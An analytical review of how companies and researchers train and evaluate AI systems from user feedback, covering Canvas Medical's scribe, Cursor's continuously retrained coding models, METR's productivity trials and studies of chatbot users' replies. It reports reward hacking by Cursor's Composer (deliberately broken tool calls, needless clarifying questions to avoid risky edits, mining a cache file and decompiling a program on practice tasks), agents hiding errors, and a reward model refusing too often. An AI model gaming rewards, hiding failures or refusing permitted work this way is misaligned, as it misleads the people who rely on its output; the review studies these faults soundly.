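Researchers at Abridge have tried to use doctors' comments to build a better test of the company's notes. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn comments on about 22,000 consultations into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the note gives a timeline for follow-up. They removed duplicates and questions that an LLM judge could not apply reliably, which left 25 questions for the part of the note that covers diagnosis and treatment.

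The checklist covered 98.8% of the comments by the researchers' measure, but a list of ten questions that a model had written without seeing any comments covered 97.8%. The checklist, which had 15 more questions, was better at detecting notes that the researchers had deliberately damaged, and only its scores were significantly higher for the notes that experts preferred. It is hard to say how much of this advantage came from the doctors' comments and how much from the extra questions.

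The checklist is also limited to what users mention, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so it might never include a question about an error that doctors routinely miss.

### How Canvas Medical dealt with 107 comments

Shah and colleagues, a team led by staff at Canvas Medical, an American company that sells electronic health record software, describe what happened to individual complaints about the company's AI scribe, Hyperscribe. They report on 107 comments that clinicians at client practices wrote between September and December 2025. The company linked each comment to an internal investigation record.

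Hyperscribe transcribes the audio, picks out what the doctor wants recorded or done, fills in the details, and converts each item into an entry in the patient's chart, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. It can log every stage, so engineers can find where an error began.

One clinician praised a note but complained that it had recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. The engineers traced this to the second stage, where the prompt was vague about who was speaking. They rewrote the prompt to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and switched to a transcription service better at telling voices apart. Complaints of this kind then fell to two.

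For other comments, the engineers changed the software if the fault was real and they could repair it. If the scribe was working as designed and the clinician had expected something else, the company explained how the scribe worked and recorded the outcome as "customer education". It logged requests for new features for later, and adapted the scribe for practices that wanted notes in a particular form.

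| Subject of the comments | Comments | Outcomes listed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate chart entries | 42 | 2 fixes, 2 customer education, 2 customisation |
| Recording controls and workflow | 22 | 3 fixes, 2 feature requests |
| Too much or too little detail | 18 | 5 customer education, 2 customisation |
| Statements credited to the wrong person | 8 | 1 fix |
| Praise | 26 | None needed |

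Some comments covered more than one subject, so the counts add up to more than 107. At least 81 comments contained something other than praise, but the table lists only 19 outcomes, six of which were fixes. One fix may have dealt with several complaints, but readers still can't tell what happened to most of them.

"Customer education" was the most common outcome, which deserves some suspicion because the company decides whether its own product is working as designed, and explaining the design takes less work than changing it. Five of the seven cases were about the level of detail in notes, where doctors disagree and there may be no single right answer. But if several clinicians misunderstand the same feature, its design may be the problem.

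Some problems deserve an investigation after a single report. Shah and colleagues mention a problem that needed longer research, in which one patient's data contaminated another's for unclear reasons.

Before releasing a change to Hyperscribe, Canvas tested it offline on 823 cases, most of them excerpts from real consultations. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) explains the scoring. For each case, two clinicians separately compared several AI notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a weighted list of what a good note should contain. The company accepted a list only if an LLM judge using it scored the best note above the worst in all three repeated runs. Each new version of Hyperscribe then wrote ten notes per case for the judge to score, at a cost of about $3,600.

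These tests could not cover everything clinicians complained about. For example, one clinician could not stop a recording while it was paused, a problem that scoring the quality of written notes would not have revealed.

### Did the fixes improve the scribe?

Error reports fell from 78.6% of the comments in September to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues regard this as evidence that acting on feedback improved the product.

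These percentages may come from very few comments. The company doesn't publish monthly counts, but the September figures fit 11 error reports and 2 positive comments out of 14, and the December figures fit 6 and 9 out of 20. If those are the counts and every comment was independent, the 49-point fall in the share of error reports has a margin of error of about 29 points either way, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But if December had 40 comments, the same percentage would mean 12 error reports, one more than in September. To know whether errors became rarer, we would need the number of error reports per thousand notes.

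The comments are also not independent, because one person can write many of them. Suppose one frustrated doctor wrote 9 of the 14 September comments, all of them error reports, and other doctors wrote the remaining 5, including 2 error reports. Error reports then make up 11 of the 14 comments, or 79%. By December the frustrated doctor has stopped using the scribe, and the others write 20 comments, 40% of which are error reports, as before. The overall share has fallen from 79% to 40%, even though the scribe has not changed. Shah and colleagues concede that their sample may overrepresent enthusiastic users.

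The offline evaluation provides a check that doesn't depend on who sends feedback. The median score started at 84.0%. It was 83.9% after changes to prompts and guardrails, 83.6% after engineers restructured the data passed between stages, and 83.3% after they changed how the scribe picks out instructions from complex visits. The company made these kinds of changes in response to complaints. Canvas then moved to newer underlying models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the median rose to 94.7%. Shah and colleagues say that better models seem to have contributed more than changes to prompts or data formats.

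The fixes may still have helped. Mistakes about who was speaking may occur in only about one note in fifty, and correcting so few notes would barely move the median. For that fault, the sequence from complaint to cause to repair is also more convincing evidence than the overall mix of comments. But the engineers changed the prompt and the transcription service together, and the before-and-after comparison rests on eight comments. They could have run the old and new prompts on recordings in which patients talk about their relatives, and counted the mistakes.

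The evaluation was more useful for checking that changes did not make the notes worse. It showed that Canvas could send simpler steps to smaller models, saving an estimated 20% to 30%, while the median score stayed at 94.8%. This check may become less sensitive as the notes improve. With the newer models, at least a quarter of the notes scored 100%, and there was less agreement between clinicians' lists about which notes were better.

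Canvas could have tested whether its fixes had helped users by running an A/B test across its client practices, with the same underlying models in both groups. It could then have compared error reports per thousand notes and asked doctors in both groups to check a few randomly chosen notes.

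## Retraining Cursor's coding models on what programmers keep

Doctors commented on fewer than one in a hundred of the consultations that their AI scribe wrote up, but programmers who use Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, give feedback whenever they accept, ignore, keep or rewrite what its models produce. Cursor turns this implicit feedback into reward signals and can retrain and release a model several times a day. It has plenty of data, but it still has to work out what it can infer when a programmer keeps a line of code.

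### When to suggest nothing

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next. The editor shows the prediction if the model is confident enough, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled over 400 million requests a day.

Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so the model has to withhold suggestions that are likely to be wrong. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter for this. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the filter scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor's engineers instead trained the Tab model itself to withhold suggestions.

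They explain the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Making no suggestion earns 0, so the model should make one only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

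Cursor chose the 25% threshold, and users' reactions can't determine it. A team can set any threshold t by setting the reward at 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection, so choosing 25% means deciding that an unwanted suggestion does a third as much harm as a wanted one does good. The real reward is more complicated because it also depends on the size of a suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

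The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 in the same amount of work, and programmers would again accept about 30. They would reject 49 instead of 70, so unwanted suggestions would interrupt them 30% less often.

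Whether a programmer pressed Tab is good evidence of whether a suggestion was an unwanted interruption, since the programmer knows that best. It is weaker evidence of the code's quality, because a programmer can accept a line and delete it a minute later. The record of rejections can also be crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an outside team's version of the method, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer checked a long suggestion for 11 seconds and then accepted it, this method would still count it as rejected.

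### A new version every five hours

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, does larger jobs. It reads files, runs commands and edits code on a programmer's instructions. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company retrains it on live use:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) of these interactions.
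2. Software converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make highly rewarded actions more likely.
4. Engineers run the new version through offline evaluations to check that it has not become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and begins again.

The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor says little about the second step. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano said the team looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about an output, but he would not describe the reward.

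Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how Cursor judges the agent in its experiments. One measure, the Keep Rate, is the fraction of the agent's changes that are still in the user's code after fixed intervals. For another, a language model reads the user's next message for signs of satisfaction. Cursor takes a move to the next feature as strong evidence that the agent did its job, and a pasted error report as evidence that it did not.

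Cursor trains on real users because people are much harder to simulate than computers. It still does most of the training in simulation, for reasons that Cassano and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure supplier, gave in the podcast. In simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, making it possible to tell precisely which attempts were better, while a real request yields only one attempt. Simulation also keeps bad attempts from reaching customers, so they only waste some computing time. The model also has to be good before live training starts, or nobody will use it and there will be no feedback.

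The cycle has to be short because the training method, called a policy gradient, estimates how a small change in the weights would alter the average reward, and the estimate is valid only if the data come from the version being changed. Suppose the current version often adds an unnecessary comment to every function, and users delete the comments. One update may be enough to fix this. Training on the same deletions again would then penalize a habit the model no longer had, and the model might stop writing useful comments too, because the same weights produce them. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of over-correction as a reason for using fresh data. For Tab, which gets its feedback sooner, Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

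Frequent releases can let small losses add up unnoticed. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release 144 in a month. If each were 0.1% worse than the last in some respect, no ordinary evaluation would detect the change, but the total loss after a month would be 13%. The company can guard against this by comparing each new version with a fixed older one as well as with the previous one.

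### What the A/B test measured

Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up, and latency fell by 10.3%.

Jackson and colleagues give no error bars, sample sizes or starting rates. The missing error bars are probably the least serious omission. If users had been keeping 80% of edits, a 2.28% relative rise would bring that to about 82%, and with roughly 4,000 edits in each group, the difference would be two standard errors. The number needed is actually higher, because edits by one person tend to be kept or discarded together, but Cursor has far more data than that. The missing starting rates matter more, because readers need them to work out how big the improvement was. If users had been sending dissatisfied follow-ups to 10% of responses, the change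 would prevent about one such follow-up in every 320 responses.

The test's measures also closely resemble Composer's reward. Part of that reward comes from its edits, and the rest presumably includes signs of user dissatisfaction. The results are therefore not independent evidence that users are better off, and the same was true of the thumbs-ups in OpenAI's test of GPT-4o.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of speed from the effects of other changes. People dislike waiting, as Anthropic learned from complaints about Claude Code's frozen screen, so a faster agent might receive fewer dissatisfied replies even if its code were no better. Cursor could test this by giving a third group of users the new version slowed to the speed of the old one. If those users still kept more edits and complained less than users of the old version, the improvement would have to come from something other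 than speed.

The test did not measure whether the code was still good months later. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is long enough for a programmer to notice that a program crashes, but not that it is hard to maintain.

### Broken commands and needless questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking in live training. The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor's engineers had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call. Because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward, Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task.

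Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt then scores −0.4 on average (0.3 − 0.7), while a broken tool call in effect scores 0 because the example is discarded. The same incentive teaches Tab to stay silent when its chances are poor. Cursor wants silence from a completion model in that case, but a programmer who asks an agent to fix something wants it to try. The engineers fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, an honest attempt scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of success. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the fault.

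In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since code it had not written could not lower its reward. Some questions are useful because requests are often ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a fix the agent would have edited less and less. The engineers noticed this through monitoring, which included the percentage of responses containing edits, and changed the reward until that percentage was stable.

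Cursor doesn't explain the new rule, and the right one isn't obvious. A fixed penalty for every question would encourage the agent to guess when it ought to ask. Even if the editing rate has stopped falling, the agent may still ask at the wrong times.

The Keep Rate could have made this fault look like progress. Suppose the agent makes 100 edits and the programmer keeps 80. After it learns to avoid risky edits, it makes only 60, and the programmer keeps 57. The Keep Rate rises from 80% to 95%, but the programmer has 23 fewer useful edits.

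### Do real users expose cheating?

Cursor argues that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also harder to get away with. Jackson and colleagues write that a model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". Each attempted hack in live training therefore exposes a flaw in the reward. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it by definition produces a better model.

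That last claim is true but doesn't help, because reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want. The two cases also support the argument only modestly. Broken tool calls must have annoyed users, but the training system discarded those examples, so the annoyance didn't affect training. Engineers caught the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring the model's behaviour. Programmers had good reason to complain about the questions, and some may have, but Cursor's account doesn't mention any complaints.

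Monitoring also catches cheating in simulation. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes a model that, during simulated training, began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes using no tool but the terminal. The team noticed this and added rewards to correct such habits.

The next version of the model found more sophisticated ways to cheat. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes practice tasks in which engineers deleted a feature from a working program and asked the model to rebuild it. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code's definition. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. Cursor found both cases with AI monitoring tools, without help from users.

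Feedback from real users helps with faults they can see and dislike, but much less with faults that please them. Suppose a program crashes and the agent responds by hiding the error message. The programmer sees no error, keeps the edit and moves on to the next feature. The agent has done well on both of Heule and Katz's measures, and a model trained on them would learn to hide more errors. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to hide failed bookings in much the same way.

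Cursor also checks its models with offline evaluations. Its own test, CursorBench, consists of tasks from its engineers' coding sessions. Cursor uses it to measure the quality of a model's code and its behaviour, as well as whether its solutions are correct. The median task requires changes to 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and the instructions are shorter and vaguer, as real requests tend to be.

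But Cursor's engineers may not work like its customers, and even a private test can leak. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, says the model's training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, so the company left the score out of its announcement.

### Can programmers tell whether AI is helping?

Even without cheating, this kind of training works only as well as users can judge the help they get. The best-known evidence on this comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 real tasks in large software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. After a programmer described a task, the researchers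 chose at random, with equal odds, whether to allow AI for it. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before they started, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

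The trial was small, and its participants were an unusual group who knew their projects extremely well. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" the more robust lesson, and suspected that "AI slows down developers" might not hold more generally.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports the results of both:

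| Programmers | Number | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than the estimates because of selection bias. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

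The estimate falls when programmers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose all tasks are equally long, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 50% on the other half, for an average of 30%. If programmers hold back half of the tasks in the second group, the average in the study falls to 23%. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

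The second trial therefore makes the original slowdown a poor guide to later tools. Showing that programmers have become better at judging the help they get would require comparing their estimates with their measured times again. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, puts the time saving at 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Programmers may therefore have some idea of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much.

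The edits that programmers keep in Cursor may be reasonable evidence that the code was acceptable but little evidence that it saved time. A programmer can be right that an edit works and still misjudge how long it took to write instructions, wait and check the result. A lack of complaints is worse evidence, since the programmers in METR's first trial believed they were saving time while they were losing it.

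Programmers also differ in what they will accept. According to Cursor, a University of Chicago study of tens of thousands of its users found that junior programmers were more likely to accept code from Tab, while senior ones were more likely to accept it from agents. If senior programmers became a larger share of the agent's users, its acceptance rate could rise without any change to the model. The same study found that companies merged 39% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program) after the agent became the default. Becker and colleagues warn that such counts can rise without any gain in productivity, for instance if people split the same work into smaller pieces.

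### When nobody reads the code

Keeping an edit counts as a judgement of it only if someone has looked at it. According to Cursor data reported in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the share of programmers who let agents commit code (save it to the project's history) without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a single month, around the release of Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026.

Suppose programmers check every edit and keep 80%. If they then check only half, and all the unchecked edits stay in place, the Keep Rate rises to 90% (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 100) even though the agent is no better. An A/B test would still compare versions fairly on the edits people check, but the difference between versions would look smaller because the unchecked edits would stay in place in both groups. Training would also reward bad edits that nobody noticed in time.

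Some of the problems may show up later and affect other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. The data cover AI coding tools in general and can't show that AI caused all of the increase, but they suggest that Cursor should measure what happens after the first hour.

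A second person's acceptance doesn't prove that code is good either. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which project maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests that Claude Code generated, but notes that quality might still decline as such changes accumulate over months.

Cursor expects that as agents take on longer jobs, users will respond less often, but each response should be more informative because users will be judging finished work. The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. These would suit teams with their own conventions, but estimates based on one organisation's feedback would be much noisier. With a thousandth of the data, the standard error would be about 32 times as large (the square root of 1,000). The model could also learn a team's bad habits more easily.

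Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including exchanges between programmers and agents. Neither the Grok 4.5 announcement nor the one for Composer 2.5 mentions the five-hour cycle, so it is unclear whether Cursor still uses it. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to Cursor (2026). Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product had become Grok Build by the end of November.

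The published A/B results justify releasing an updated agent that Cursor can replace within hours. To show that continuous retraining makes programmers more productive, the company would need a longer experiment with different measures. It could randomly assign some teams a frozen version of the agent and others the continuously retrained one for three months. Engineers who didn't know which version each team had used could then review a random sample of the code each team kept, and count the bugs and the hours spent fixing them.

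## Experiments on training models from what users say in conversation

A programmer who types "no, I meant the other file" tells Cursor what was wrong with its agent's edit, whereas the company has to guess the reason when a programmer just deletes the edit. Chatbot users send replies like this unprompted. The replies are implicit feedback because the user is usually trying to get a better answer rather than to rate the last one.

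Most experiments on users' replies use two public collections of about a million conversations each. WildChat comes from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their chat logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the makers of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Most of the models in them date from 2023 and are far weaker than today's, so users may complain about different things now.

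### Finding the complaints

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted user replies that gave feedback into five kinds. One of the three researchers read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found 101 such replies in 77 of the conversations.

| Kind of reply | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "What I'm after is a summary" | 37 |
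| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Complaint with a correction | "No, I meant the other file" | 18 |
| Bare complaint | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you" | 9 |

People don't fully agree on which replies count. A second reader checked some of the same conversations, and the two readers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

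Software did much worse. Given the five categories, a language model flagged 134 replies but correctly identified only 58 of the 101, so more than half of its flags were false alarms. Some of those false alarms were debatable. The categories clearly helped, because when the researchers dropped them and just asked for signs of how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human labels. It often picked the user's opening request, which comes before there is any answer to judge.

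In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) wrote a better prompt and tested it on conversations in which they had labelled every reply. GPT-4o-mini still found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of its flags were right. They also report that the model was worse at telling feedback from other replies than at the harder task of separating praise, complaints and everything else, so these figures may not be exact. Detection has probably improved since. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a larger model and checked 200 of its labels by hand. Most of the replies it had marked as praise or complaint were marked correctly.

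Estimates of how common feedback is vary widely, even within WildChat. Peng and colleagues classed 17% of follow-up messages as negative. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, found that about 43% of follow-ups repeated or refined an earlier request. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. The estimates probably differ mainly because the studies define feedback differently. "Could you add more detail?", for example, can be a complaint about a thin answer or just the next step in a conversation. The studies agree that praise is rare, at under 2% of follow-ups in both of the larger counts.

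Some replies get conflicting labels. Peng and colleagues treat a follow-up question on the same subject as a sign that the user is engaged and satisfied, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat a request for missing information as a mild complaint. Cursor treats a user moving to the next task as evidence of success, but Peng and colleagues count it as neutral. Researchers must choose one interpretation before training, and the choice affects what the model learns.

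### Praise and complaints that point the wrong way

A simple way to use these labels is to train a model towards answers that drew praise and away from answers that drew complaints. Liu and colleagues tried this with mixed results. They also found reason to be wary of the praise when they scored the toxicity of 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 random ones from each collection. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. In examples the researchers read, users praised the model for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many were trying to persuade the model to ignore its safety rules and used praise as encouragement.

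The difference in toxicity was small, and the researchers don't say how much of the praise followed harmful requests. In WildChat, the prompts that drew praise were the best written on average, so much of that praise may have been deserved. But praise is so rare that a modest number of people rewarding harmful answers could still supply a large part of it.

Complaints can be misleading as training data, because users also object when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used 186,000 labelled replies to train a reward model, a program that rates a chatbot's replies during training. Only about 572 of the labels (0.3%) were unjustified complaints about refusals. Correcting them raised the reward model's score on dangerous requests, where it should prefer the refusal, from 28.5% to 90.4%.

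The correction also lowered the reward model's score on harmless requests, where it should prefer the helpful answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%. Before the correction the model had favoured answering almost everything, and afterwards it favoured refusing too often. The average of this score and the safety score still rose from 63% to 81%, but a company that looked only at the safety score would have missed the new fault.

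Votes can mislead in similar ways. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), another Meta team trained a chatbot partly on heart reactions. The version that put the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them in an A/B test, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and it said "bye" too often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user can deliberately distort a model trained on votes.

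### Training on what the complaint says

When users complain about an answer, they often explain how to improve it. If a user writes that a chart needs a label on its vertical axis, a model can add one, and a company can train on the improved answer.

Liu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints. It wrote one set from scratch, seeing only the request, and another after reading the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate one set or the other. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to randomly chosen requests. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. The two tests use different scales. These are the results with training data from WildChat:

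| Answers used for training | Vicuna, short questions | Mistral, short questions | Vicuna, harder requests | Mistral, harder requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests with complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests with complaints, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

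Training with the complaint gave the best results for both models on the short questions. On the harder requests, it gave the worst results of the three kinds of training, and Vicuna did worse than before training. The pattern was similar with data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, except that Mistral gained nothing from the complaints on the short questions either.

The researchers suggest that the harder requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. The method seems likely to teach this habit, because it trains the model to respond to the original request with an answer written to satisfy the later complaint, even though the request didn't mention what the user turned out to want.

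Jin and colleagues had more success. They had a small Llama model rewrite its own answers after reading the complaints, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. They also gave it a short description of each user's preferences, drawn from that person's earlier chats. An LLM judge compared its answers with the original ChatGPT answers in conversations not used in training. The model won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after. A version trained on rewrites made without the complaints won 46.3%, so the complaints account for only about 6 of the roughly 20 points gained.

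The researchers also used a reward model to remove rewrites that scored lower than the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without this filter, the improvement shrank to 2.5 points. Ten people who compared answers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time. They did not compare it with the model trained on rewrites from scratch, so we can't tell from their preferences whether the complaints made the difference.

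Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid rewriting altogether. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only one word. The researchers show the model the objection and calculate how likely it now is to produce each word of its old answer. For each word, the training signal is

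log (probability after seeing the reply ÷ probability before)

If the probability of "water" falls from 40% to 10%, the signal is log(0.25), or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely in that position. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing from it, so there is much less need to detect complaints first.

The researchers saw modest improvements when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected for containing feedback. The model's score on following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its score on a set of hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding, rose from 14.0% to 15.5%. Training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations raised the instruction score only to 84.5% and lowered the score on hard prompts to 13.4%.

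### When the judge misses the correction

All three of these experiments relied at least partly on language models to score the answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that such judges are biased against answers that use feedback. They took 1,000 real complaints, keeping only those that seemed to apply to anyone who asked the same question, and had a large model and a small one revise the answers with and without the complaint. One LLM judge checked whether each revision had fixed the problem, and another picked the better of the two revisions. The researchers did the same with 2,000 answers in which they had planted errors.

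| Model revising the answer | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge picked the corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Small, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |
| Large, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Small, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |

The figures in the paper's text are slightly lower for the small model on planted errors. The last column covers only the cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the other revision did not, so the judge should have picked the one made with the complaint every time.

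Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without the complaint were more likely to improve style, and they think the polish swayed the judge. They also found that a model is worse at judging problems it can't solve alone. When the large model judged the small model's revisions, it picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time for errors the large model could fix unaided, but only 72.2% for errors it could fix only with feedback. A company that used such a judge to decide whether complaints were worth training on would undervalue the complaints that add the most.

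Some of the judge's mistakes on real complaints may have occurred because it lacked information about what the user wanted. When it compared two revisions, it was given the user's request but not the complaint. In a similar comparison by Liu and colleagues, a reward model preferred answers that used the complaint to answers written from scratch only 19% of the time when it was given just the original request, but 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint. Much of the apparent bias disappeared once the reward model had the same information as the writer, although answers that used the complaint still did no better than those written from scratch.

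The results on real complaints also depend on the judge that decided what counted as fixed. The researchers compared its decisions with human annotations and got a kappa of 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real complaints. If the judge and the human each called 60% of revisions fixed, they would agree on 52% by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A kappa of 0.24 would put them 24% of the way from there to full agreement, or at about 64%. The check covered only 63 revisions, so even this low agreement is an uncertain estimate.

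The judge's mistakes may not be random. It read the complaint and checked whether the revision addressed it, so a revision that repeated the complaint's wording might pass without solving the problem. Random mistakes would instead make the benefit of feedback look smaller than it is. The 34% and 54% figures are even less reliable, because the same judge selected the cases in which the corrected answer should have won.

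The planted errors give firmer evidence because the researchers knew what was wrong. Feedback on these errors helped both models, but the judge still failed to pick the large model's corrected answer in almost half of the cases where it should have won. Most of these tests used feedback that explained how to fix the error, but real users often don't explain this. Feedback that only identified the answer as wrong increased the share of errors fixed, by 3.4 percentage points for the large model and 10.3 for the small one.

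### Thanks for a failure

These experiments used a fixed set of complaints, but when a company trains continuously, as Cursor has done, mistakes can also build up. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this in 127 runs lasting up to a year. In most of them, a very small language model worked as a shopping assistant, attempting 30 purchases a day for simulated customers. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes.

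When the judge knew the true outcome, the assistant's score on test purchases rose from 13 out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the assistant judged its own work, its score rose to about 55 in the first week but fell to 27 by the end of the second.

Kongsilp then used a separate model to score each attempt from the customer's reactions alone. Some simulated customers were polite even when the assistant failed. One, whose assistant had bought nothing, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The scoring model gave this the top score, and the failed attempt became a training example. In three of five runs, the assistant was trained on one to three such attempts on the first night. Its score fell to 3 or below the next day and never recovered, because it had mostly stopped buying anything.

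A few mistakes could have this effect because a beginner fails most of the time. Suppose 27 of the day's 30 attempts fail, and the reader accepts one in ten of the failures and half of the successes. It then accepts about 2.7 failures and 1.5 successes, so nearly two thirds of the training examples are failures, even though the reader rejected 90% of the failed attempts.

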